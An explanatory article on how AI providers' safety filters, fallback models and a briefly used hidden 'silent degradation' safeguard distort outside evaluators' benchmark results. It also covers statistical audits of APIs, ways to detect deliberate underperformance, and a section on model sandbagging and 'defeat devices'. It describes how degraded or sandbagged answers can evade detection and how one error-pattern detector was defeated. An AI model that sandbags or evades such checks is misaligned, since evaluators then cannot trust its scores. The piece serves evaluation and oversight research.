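# How AI providers' safety filters distort outside evaluators' results

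## How does a provider's safety filter get into an outside evaluator's data?

Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model by anyone other than the company that built it, such as university groups, government institutes and firms that publish model rankings. Evaluators usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. For most leading models, the evaluator has no copy of the model and uses a script to send questions to the provider's servers and receive the answers through an application programming interface (API). This is called API-based evaluation. In weights-based evaluation, the evaluator downloads the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, and runs them on their own machines. This is possible only if the developer has released the weights.

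Providers place safety filters between their models and the public. A filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories, and it can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Providers built these filters to keep people from using a model to make weapons or break into computers, but the filters also run on evaluators' requests. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, runs its checks on every user request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, so it screens benchmark questions the same way as any other request.

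### The path of one question

Suppose an evaluator's script is about to send Fable 5 a question from a graduate biology test: which of four mutations would most likely stop the protein shell of a gene-therapy virus from assembling? The correct answer is C.

A provider's account rules may stop an evaluator from sending a test question at all. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic insisted on keeping all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 on those terms, as the newsletter *The Batch* reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Evaluators can also lose access when a provider suspends a model for everyone. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying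 Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for all users until July 1.

The input filter checks the question next. If the classifier labels it as dangerous biology, the provider stops the request there. In a filter block like this one, the provider's filter stops a request, so the tested model gives no complete answer. The evaluator may still have to pay for the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use the API, lists biology among the categories in which the company charges for a blocked request even if the model returned no output. The charge is meant to deter people from probing the filters at scale.

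A question that passes the input filter reaches the model, which may still decline it because developers train models to turn down harmful requests. This is a model refusal. The effects of this training are in the weights, so they remain when somebody downloads the model, whereas the filter stays on the provider's servers. Anthropic distinguishes filter blocks from model refusals, but its API labels both "refusal".

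Once the model starts to answer, an output filter checks the text as it appears and can cut it off partway. Anthropic describes blocks that arrive after part of the answer has been sent, and tells developers to discard the fragment, so *The Batch* oversimplified when it wrote that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* dates this kind of filter to the Claude 4 models, which came before Fable.

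The last stage is fallback, in which the provider or the evaluator passes a blocked request to another, usually weaker, model. The script may then receive a complete and correct "C" from a model the evaluator didn't mean to test. If the answer was arriving piece by piece when the filter stopped it, the fallback model may continue from the text already written, so the script receives an answer written partly by each model.

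The evaluator now has to record a score. Suppose the test has 100 questions. Fable 5 answers 80 and gets 72 right. The filter blocks the other 20, and the fallback model gets 12 of those right.

- The blocked-as-failure score, which counts every blocked item as failed, is 72%.
- The answered-only score, which leaves the blocked items out, is 90%.
- The fallback score, which counts the fallback model's answers too, is 84%.

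Providers also have to choose how to handle blocked tasks when they test their own products. In the benchmark table of *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5's successor, blocked tasks scored zero on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. On most of the other tests, an older Claude model completed the blocked tasks.

### Three things a test may be asking

What a block on the virus question means depends on what the evaluator wanted to find out.

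Many evaluators want to measure underlying capability, meaning what the model can do when neither filters nor its own refusals stop it. They can't tell from a blocked response which answer the model would have picked. Random losses would even out over a long test, but these don't because the filter removes questions by topic, blocking those on virology, for example, while leaving those on history.

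Other evaluators study whether the model tends to help with a request or decline it, which a block can hide. If the filter stops a request before it reaches the model, the model has shown neither caution nor recklessness, and an evaluator who records a refusal attributes the filter's decision to the model. A block in mid-answer is slightly more informative because the model had begun to respond, but that evidence is in the partial answer, which developers are supposed to discard.

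A third group tests the deployed system, which is the model together with the filters, instructions and account rules that ordinary users meet. For this group the block is the result, and whether it is a good one depends on the question. Blocking a question about how to make a pathogen spread more easily would count in the safeguards' favour. If the question was about gene therapy, the evaluator may well record a false positive, which is a harmless request that the filter stopped.

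Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Fable 5, gives some results for the model without the new safeguards, to reflect its underlying capability, and others with them, to reflect what the general public gets. For much of its testing on biological and chemical weapons, the company used a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Even that version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. An outsider with an ordinary API account can test only the deployed system, and must infer from those results how the model would perform without the safeguards or without the refusal training.

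### One model in two configurations

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with additional safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a few selected partners, starting with companies that defend critical software. Because the weights are identical, a gap between the two on the same test should come from something outside the model, such as the safeguards.

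In cybersecurity, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable public model, on skills such as writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but it made no progress on Anthropic's cyber evaluations when the filter was set to block. With fallback switched on, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering in its place.

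Fable 5's new classifiers cover four areas:

- **Cybersecurity.** The filter takes in offensive tasks in a broad sense, including reconnaissance and movement through a network as well as exploits.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. At launch Fable 5 diverted most requests in the whole field.
- **Distillation.** This is the use of one model's answers to train a competing model.
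- **Frontier AI development.** The targets are jobs such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips for them. At first this safeguard worked by silent degradation, making answers worse without telling the user, according to the original wording that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted; Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback within days.

The invented virus question is close to what the biology filter mainly targets. Anthropic had tested its models on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of this kind of viral shell, and they beat specialised protein models built for such work. The company cited the result as promising for gene therapy and as a reason for the filter, because the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. The filter is therefore strictest in the areas where someone evaluating capability has most to learn.

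What happens after a block depends on where the request came from. Anthropic set up its web, desktop and mobile apps to send the request automatically to the most recent Opus model and notify the user. By default, the API instead stops the request and returns a reason with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A developer can then resend the request to another model, or opt in to having Anthropic's servers do so. Some other Claude interfaces switch to Opus automatically; the user cannot turn this off, and the only trace is an event in the session record. *The Batch* described evaluators who ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to search the logs to separate out the tasks that Opus had answered.

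Two evaluators could therefore send the virus question to "Fable 5" on the same afternoon, and one could record a blank while the other records a correct answer from Opus. A single block can also affect later answers in a longer test. According to Anthropic, once its servers have switched a conversation to the substitute model, they can send later requests in that conversation that have fallback enabled straight to the substitute for about an hour.

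### Why the filters were so broad

Every filter of this kind trades coverage, the share of harmful requests it catches, against precision, the share of its blocks that hit something harmful. Anthropic chose coverage, saying that a broad filter let it launch Fable 5 sooner and that it would improve precision afterwards. It deliberately set the classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably benign, an approach it later called a "safety margin", and made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that improving precision first would have meant weeks or months of delay for all users, including the many who never ask about biology.

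The safeguards had a modest effect on the general public. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Benchmarks contain far more hard science and security work than everyday use does, and most of the figures that *The Batch* collected are considerably higher, although they are shares of tasks or questions and not exactly comparable with a share of sessions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported that nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

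### How the filters have changed since

Anthropic has adjusted the filters repeatedly, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it had a new cybersecurity classifier trained to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic narrowed its biology filter and measured a drop of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks, mostly on health and classroom questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so the filter would most likely still have blocked the invented question.

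Fable 5.1 followed in September with a looser cybersecurity filter. Anthropic let the model look for software vulnerabilities, but requests for exploit writing and penetration testing (trial attacks on a system to find its weak points) still went to Opus. Anthropic also eased the 30-day rule and let eligible enterprise customers use Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 with zero data retention. The current version, Fable 5.2, keeps the basic design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.2. Organisations in those two fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

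Anthropic also lists classifiers that can decline a request in models below the top of its range (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), so a substitute model may block the question too. The substitute has changed too. An evaluator who ran the same biology test under the name Fable 5 with fallback on in June and again in late August would have put it through two different filters. The blocked questions would have gone to Opus 4.8 the first time and Opus 5 the second.

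## How can an evaluator tell a filter block from a refusal, an error or a weak answer?

If the virus question gets no usable answer, the provider's filter may have stopped it, the model may have declined, the connection may have failed, or the model may have got the biology wrong. An outside evaluator sees only the response and any data the provider attaches, so whether they can tell these cases apart depends mostly on what the provider chooses to report. Some providers label their blocks, but if a provider silently degrades the answer instead, the evaluator sees what looks like an ordinary mediocre reply.

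### Labelled blocks

The reason that Anthropic's API returns with a block has two main parts. The "stop reason", a field that records why the text ended, has the value "refusal", and a second field usually names a category:

- "cyber"
- "bio"
- "frontier_llm", for help with developing competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model write out its internal reasoning
- "general_harms", for other parts of the usage policy

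The response can also carry a short explanation in English, but Anthropic tells developers not to have software interpret it because the wording changes.

Evaluators need to know a block's category because a benchmark can set off a filter unrelated to its subject. Many test prompts ask a model to put its reasoning in a tagged section or a separate data field before the final answer. Anthropic lists such prompts as a common cause of "reasoning_extraction" blocks. An evaluator who ran a biology test and checked only the stop reason could count a block caused by the prompt's format as a biosecurity refusal. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so it advises changing the prompt.

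Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, also puts model refusals and failed input checks under the heading of refusals, but a script can tell them apart by their format:

| What happened | What the script receives |
|---|---|
| The filter blocked the request before any output | A success code, no text, stop reason "refusal" |
| The filter blocked the answer partway | A success code, a fragment of text, stop reason "refusal" |
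| The request failed an input or copyright check | An error code (400) |
| The model declined | Ordinary text |

Software that checks only for errors will miss every filter block, because Anthropic returns a block as a normal response with a success code. Anthropic also marks blocked items as "succeeded" in batches, where an evaluator submits many questions at once and collects the answers later.

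Evaluators can recognise OpenAI and xAI blocks by fixed phrases. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used these phrases to sort several thousand test runs. The benchmark gives 107 biology tasks to AI agents, which are models that work through a job in several steps with files and tools. Of these tasks, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, and 46 conceal a hazard, for example by asking the agent to produce a protein whose attached sequence file describes a toxin. The researchers ran each task three times on each of 16 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that runs the agent, for 5,136 runs in all.

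They sorted the runs in which an agent simply had to do the task as follows:

1. The harness saved the complete record of the run, including the conversation, the tool calls and their results.
2. A deterministic gate, meaning a fixed set of rules with no AI model involved, searched the record for the provider's signature. For OpenAI this was the phrase "limited access to this content for safety reasons", for xAI "Content violates usage guidelines", and for Anthropic the stop reason "refusal". A match counted as a filter block, and the sorting of that run ended there.
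3. The gate also set aside runs that had failed for technical reasons or produced no output.
4. A judge model, an AI model that the researchers used as a grader, read the full record of each remaining run and decided whether the tested model had declined the task. If so, the run counted as a model refusal.
5. Everything else counted as an attempt, whether or not the answer was any good.

In a second version of the test, the agents decided whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. They replied with either ACCEPT or REFUSE, so a program could score the replies without a judge model.

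The check for filter blocks has to come before the judge grades the run, because a filter can stop a run before the model has made any decision. Most of the apparent refusals in this study were filter blocks, which left far fewer runs for studying how the models themselves behave.

The gate detects only blocks that match its list of signatures, so if a provider reworded its message, its blocks would go uncounted until somebody noticed. Wintermute and colleagues write that all four providers they tested run a filter, but they give no signature for the fourth, Google. Blocked requests to Google's Gemini models may therefore have been classified as something else, possibly among the 509 runs, about 10% of the total, that yielded no usable output. The researchers counted these runs as not blocked, so any filter blocks among them would make the published block rates too low.

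### Missing and misleading labels

A block that arrives before any output contains no text. If the evaluator's script saves only the text, it stores an empty string, and the grading program marks the answer wrong. A crashed tool can also produce an empty string, as can a model that has used up its allowance of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). An evaluator who saved the whole response can look for the stop reason. Otherwise, the evaluator has to run the question again, possibly against a different version of the filter.

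Even when a block is labelled, an evaluator may not be able to tell which safeguard caused it. Fable 5 runs the older, narrow bioweapons filter alongside the broad new one, but the API has only one category for biology. If a question about a virus comes back marked "bio", the evaluator can't tell whether it was blocked because it resembled weapons work or merely because it resembled virology. That difference matters a lot to anyone studying false positives. Some blocks have no category, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent for cases that fit none of its named areas.

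In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers, a block ends the agent's turn and the session goes idle, much as it does when the agent finishes its work. The stop reason on a blocked turn can be "end_turn", the usual value for a normal finish, and the field with the details can be blank. Anthropic tells developers to check both fields and treat the turn as blocked if either contains "refusal".

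An evaluator can miss a fallback, in which a substitute model answers after the requested model declines. Anthropic's API normally inserts a marker where the substitute takes over. Later answers in the same conversation can lack the marker because no model declined those requests. The evaluator then has to check the field that names the answering model or the usage record that lists each attempt. If a filter stops Fable 5 after a streamed answer has begun and Opus finishes it, the opening message will still name Fable 5. A script that reads the model name only from that message will attribute Opus's text to Fable 5.

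The result can also depend on rate limits, because the API returns the original block if the fallback model has reached its limit. The same question, sent twice with the same settings, could get an answer from Opus the first time and a blank response the second. An evaluator who repeats each question to average out random variation would mistake this for inconsistency in Fable 5.

### Blocks on the evaluator's judge

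Filters can also interfere after the tested model has answered. Many evaluators use a second AI model to grade the answers, and that model is usually behind a provider's filter too. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) compared how language models moderate content through their APIs and websites. They wanted three models to judge which responses were more heavily moderated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt, citing safety reasons, although the task was to compare existing responses, not to write anything harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o completed all the judging.

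A judge that fails every time is easy to notice. Partial failure would do more damage, because the filter would probably stop the judge from grading the most explicit answers but let it grade the polite refusals. The tested model would then look more cautious than it was. The same could happen in BioSecBench-Refusal, where the judge has to read complete records of work on toxins and viruses. An evaluator can check for the problem by running the same gate on the judge's responses as on the tested model's, or by using judges from several providers, as Lipphardt and colleagues had planned.

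### Silent degradation in Claude Fable 5

All of the blocks so far leave a trace somewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic briefly used a safeguard that was meant to leave none.

The company released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, with a system card of 319 pages. A passage on page 13 described new measures against people who used the model for "frontier LLM development". (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system that Claude is.) Instead of handing such requests to an older model, Fable 5 would answer them itself, but less well, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". The original wording, which Willison quoted at length, gave three examples of how:

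- **Prompt modification.** The provider changes the text that the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- **Steering vectors.** The provider adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it works, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning.** The provider trains a small add-on to the model's weights and switches it on for selected requests.

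Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be higher for an evaluator who studies whether AI models can do AI research, because the tests could well ask the model to build systems for training large models, which is the work the safeguard targeted. If the safeguard lowered the model's score, the model would appear further from automating AI research than it really was.

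Within hours, critics were objecting that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would keep academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A researcher who got a poor result on a training task could not tell whether they had found a weakness in Fable 5 or set off the safeguard. Researchers whose work was unrelated to what the safeguard targeted had the same doubt, because they couldn't rule out a false positive.

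In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, even if they were frustrating, and asked why it hadn't used the same kind for AI research. Others saw a commercial motive. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who wrote that this "secret sabotage" helped the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried.

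Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, June 10, telling *Wired* and *Fortune* that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. It said that requests that triggered the safeguard would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason. On June 11 the company published a revised system card. According to the changelog, an earlier version described different safeguards, but the original passage has been removed and can now be found mainly in quotations by people who objected to it.

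Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. According to the company, a hidden one can have a narrower target, which let it ship quickly with very few false positives. The argument has some merit, because users who see a block message can reword the request until it goes through, and the provider then has to widen the filter to catch the rewordings. This is less likely with a hidden safeguard, since users who get a mediocre answer may never realise that there is anything to work around. Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers, which one would expect if visible safeguards need a broader target.

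The feedback an evaluator needs to recognise a filter also helps people evade it. Evaluators can deal more easily with a broad filter that labels its blocks than with a narrow one that doesn't. They can count and report twenty labelled blocks, but after a single hidden one, they can't be sure whether any weak answer on the topic came from the model or the filter.

Crude hidden interference may show up in a model's written reasoning. In the revised card, Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard, so a provider can probably remove at least some of these symptoms before release.

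The public learned about the Fable 5 safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that a company could use the same methods secretly. The company could switch them on and off quickly, or aim them at one group of users or even one person, and outsiders would find this very hard to discover. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use such undisclosed interventions, and to publish a "system spec" that covers how the whole deployed system behaves, as well as the model.

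### Statistical tests of what an API is serving

Customers face a related problem when a company advertises one model and quietly serves a cheaper one. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this substitution, and an evaluator might try using them to detect silent degradation.

The basic design comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor picks a set of prompts and collects several replies to each from two places: the API under suspicion, and a reference that they trust, such as a copy of the model's published weights running on their own computer. They then measure how similar the replies are. In the version that worked best, the similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which both have the same token. The auditor combines these counts into one distance:

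distance = average similarity within the reference replies + average similarity within the API replies − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both sets of replies come from the same model with the same settings, two replies from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set, and the distance between the sets should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and recompute the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, that is evidence that the API is serving something else.

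With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical distortion about three times in four. The distortions included quantization, in which the provider stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (each one company's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

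Silent degradation is harder to catch because it affects only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that substitutes another model only part of the time and tries to recognise the auditor's questions. Its test therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but the auditor still needs full access to a reference model. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) lets the auditor choose each new prompt based on earlier results, favouring prompts that have already revealed a difference while still trying unfamiliar ones. This method would suit audits of a safeguard that reacts to particular topics. In the experiment, though, the advertised model was small enough to run locally, and the researchers simulated the provider's decisions about which prompts to divert.

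Honest providers also differ in ways that can ruin a test, such as how randomly they set the model to pick its words or what standing instructions they add. *AgentProv* (2026) examined nine endpoints and found signs of hidden instructions in five, where the API consistently counted more input tokens than the auditor had sent. The test by Gao and colleagues rejected all five and the rank-based test rejected four, though nobody outside could say whether any of them was serving the wrong model. An evaluator could also use token counts to look for prompt modification, as long as the provider includes its additions in the count. Steering vectors and small changes to the weights add no input tokens, so the count would not reveal them.

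TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test meant to allow for honest variation. The test measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. A difference in settings tends to make all the replies more surprising or all of them less so, so the test first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the replies that are still far too surprising and compares the count with those from a range of honest configurations. When the auditors simulated a provider that diverted 10% of requests, the test's power with 200 requests ranged from 33% to 100% across its four main comparisons. The two earlier tests, calibrated on the same honest configurations, had zero power in the two comparisons that included them.

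However, API-TAIL had trouble detecting substitutes that were similar to the advertised model. In one setup that imitated ordinary use, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. The test caught none of the cases with 10% substitution and only 7% of those with 25%. A lightly weakened copy of the advertised model is presumably even more similar to it than the previous release, so it may be harder to detect.

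These methods all need a trustworthy reference, and an ordinary outsider has none for Fable 5 because they can't access the weights or Mythos 5. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used official APIs as the reference when it checked unofficial resellers, which makes sense if the reseller is the suspect. If the official provider is the suspect, both samples pass through the same safeguard, so the replies match and the test finds nothing wrong. The study also cautions that a match covers only the prompts sampled and doesn't certify the whole service, so a test on encyclopedia text would reveal little about requests for training code.

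An auditor can instead compare an API with its own past behaviour, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does. This could catch a provider that starts to degrade answers after launch. Fable 5 had its hidden safeguard from the first day, so auditors had no earlier, undegraded behaviour to compare with.

### Comparing a service with itself

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a way to test, without an outside reference, whether companies that resell access to models deliver the amount of reasoning that customers pay for. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the expensive setting and once at a cheaper one, and checks which answer is better. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, each is equally likely to win, so the probability of seven wins in a row for the expensive setting is less than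 1%. The auditor adds up the evidence pair by pair and stops when it is strong enough.

The method worked on 20 of 27 models. In a controlled trial, it passed every honest service and wrongly passed 3.7% of the dishonest ones. Six of seven commercial resellers failed on at least one model.

This method works because the auditor controls the reasoning setting and can ask for less reasoning. No outsider can ask a provider to turn off a hidden safeguard, so the nearest equivalent is to change whatever might trigger it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes varying one possible trigger at a time and looking for a change in behaviour that is concentrated on one of them. For example, an evaluator could give Fable 5 the same programming problem twice, once as part of a system for training a large language model and once as part of a weather simulation. If the answers were much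 worse in the first version over many pairs, something would be reacting to the topic.

Changing the story may also change how hard the problem is, which would make the two answers less comparable than they are in the reasoning test. A classifier that understands the underlying task may also flag both versions, so there would be no gap to find.

### Whether the errors give it away

An evaluator might also look at the wrong answers, since a strong model that has been held back may fail differently from one that is actually weak. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* They trained a small add-on, with adjustable strength, that made an open model with about 4 billion parameters imitate a weaker model from the same family. Training such an add-on is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, one of the methods that Anthropic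 named.

On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the researchers could set the dial to a target score within its calibrated range and land within 1.9 percentage points of it on average. Simply telling a model to do worse was much less precise. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 for 60% of its normal performance, it still got 98% of the questions right. When they asked for 40%, it fell to 22%, below random guessing.

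The held-back model's errors were often suspicious. At the strongest settings, up to 97% of its new mistakes fell on a single answer letter, D in one model family and A in another. Even when the setting was chosen to match a weaker model's score, 46% of the errors fell on one letter, compared with 27% for the weaker model. The held-back model also got more of the easy questions wrong and more of the hard ones right. An outside evaluator could count answer letters using only the API, without access to the original model.

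An odd error pattern is good evidence that something is interfering with a model's answers, but a normal pattern doesn't rule out interference by the provider. People who sorted the reasoning mistakes by type found the same mix in the held-back model and the weak one. When the task was to call software tools in a fixed format, the held-back Qwen model's errors looked much like a weaker model's. A provider that knew about the count of answer letters could also correct for it, and Gan and colleagues found that this defeated their detector. A question about how to design a training system has no answer letters to count.

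### How sandbagging differs

Sandbagging means that a model itself underperforms on purpose. Ferrara cites experiments in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general abilities. Researchers have typically prompted or trained models to sandbag, so the results show that models can do it selectively, but not how often they do it on their own.

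Forethought calls Anthropic's Fable 5 safeguard "deliberately triggered sandbagging" and notes that Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, tells Claude not to sandbag its answers deceptively. The user gets much the same result whether the model held back or the provider's classifier triggered the change, but the difference matters a lot to an evaluator. If the model held back, the low score is evidence about its own tendencies and a reason to distrust its scores on other safety tests. If the classifier triggered the change, the score is evidence about company policy and very little evidence about what the model would do if left alone.

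Varying the topic can't show whether the model is sandbagging or the provider is degrading its answers, because either would produce the same gap between AI research and other topics. To distinguish them, an evaluator needs a copy of the model with the provider's safeguards off. Sandbagging learned in training would persist in that copy, while the provider's degradation would disappear.

Ferrara's own category, the "defeat device", includes both mechanisms that an engineer installed and ones that the model picked up in training. The term comes from vehicle emissions law and became widely known when regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect a laboratory test and pollute less during it. In Ferrara's version, an AI system must react to some feature that differs between tests and ordinary use, change its behaviour in a concealed way, and look better by the test's stated standard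 as a result. Sandbagging on a dangerous-capability test qualifies, because a low score makes the model look safe. An ordinary safety filter that openly refuses doesn't, since nothing about it is concealed.

The original Fable 5 safeguard is a borderline case. It probably falls outside the definition, because Anthropic aimed it at a topic rather than at evaluators and announced the trigger in the system card. But users weren't told when they received a weakened answer. If Anthropic had left out the disclosure on page 13, a test of AI research ability could have met all three conditions, and an outside evaluator would have had little chance of finding out.

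## Are blocked answers misread as missing capability?

Anthropic labelled most of Fable 5's blocks from the first day, so outside testers could count them and work out how much they changed the model's scores. The effect depended on the subject. In some tests it was too small to notice, but in at least one the filters reportedly stopped every task. There is much less evidence on whether anyone mistook a lowered score for a lack of ability.

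### How far the scores moved

The best-documented drop was on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that specialists get right and most other people don't. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions on which Fable 5 was blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when Vals AI counted blocked answers as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from 2nd place to 94th.

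Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the whole 37.6-point difference, which is about 75 questions. The filters must have blocked those questions, plus any that Opus 4.8 then got wrong. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about a quarter of the blocked questions right, but Fable 5 received no credit for them under the blocked-as-failure score.

Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when the firm counted blocks as failures. Averaging reduces the effect of a large drop in one field. If an index gave 20 tests equal weight, a drop of 37.6 points in one of them would lower the total by only 1.9. Vals AI's index fell by only 0.22 points, so GPQA Diamond can have had little or no weight in it. The index is a reasonable guide for a law firm choosing a model, but a biology laboratory would learn almost nothing from it about how often its questions to Fable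 5 would be blocked. Vals AI did name the tests that fallback mainly affected: GPQA, the broad academic exams MMLU Pro and MMMU, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming tasks.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 came first on the firm's Intelligence Index with 64.9. About 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, and these were mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, 9% fell back. Fable 5 scored 53% on that exam, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 working alone. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the fallback questions as on the rest, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still have led without them. On GDPval-AA, a set of office and professional tasks, only 2% fell back, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

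In ProgramBench, the extreme case, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way, without internet access or tools for taking the program apart. This is normal software engineering, but it resembles the reverse engineering that attackers do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* showed a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5, which would have scored zero if blocks counted as failures. Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench result for Fable 5 because the cyber classifiers block the test's core task. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, passed 84–93% of the hidden checks, compared with 79–88% for Opus 4.8.

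### The figures for Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) gives an agent a virtual computer and a professional job, such as preparing a financial workbook or the cutting path for a machine tool. Scripts check most of the resulting files. The paper reports that Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the public tasks when run in Claude Code. The leader was GPT-5.5, which passed 24.0% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

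*Claude's Benchmark Problems* breaks down the 22.0% pass rate. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on the diverted ones. These figures are inconsistent. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the overall pass rate would have been 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. It would be 22.0% only if about 15% had been diverted.

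The most likely explanation is that the total and the breakdown come from different sets of runs. Sun and colleagues repeated some of their runs and averaged the results. Fable 5's pass rate on one group of 55 tasks was 20.9%, or 11.5 tasks, and only averaging can produce half a task. The breakdown, however, fits a single run through the 152 public tasks, with 23 of 101 tasks passed (22.8%) and 9 of 51 (17.6%). The diverted share would then be 34%, close to the reported 35%, and the total pass rate would be 21.1%. If so, the apparent contradiction amounts to one or two tasks.

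Blocks do not seem to be the reason Fable 5 missed first place. On the tasks it did alone, GPT-5.5 still scored slightly higher, at 23.8%. If there were 101 of these tasks, the two models were one task apart. Opus 4.8 scored well below both, at 15.8%.

### The same weights with and without filters

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic's paired results for them are the closest thing to a controlled experiment, although chance and differences in test setup can also affect the scores.

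| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The SWE-bench tests measure how well a model fixes problems in real software projects, and OSWorld-Verified measures computer use. On all of these, Fable 5 scored within half a point of Mythos 5. The filters apparently lowered Fable 5's scores little, if at all, in ordinary programming, where it kept a large lead over Opus 4.8.

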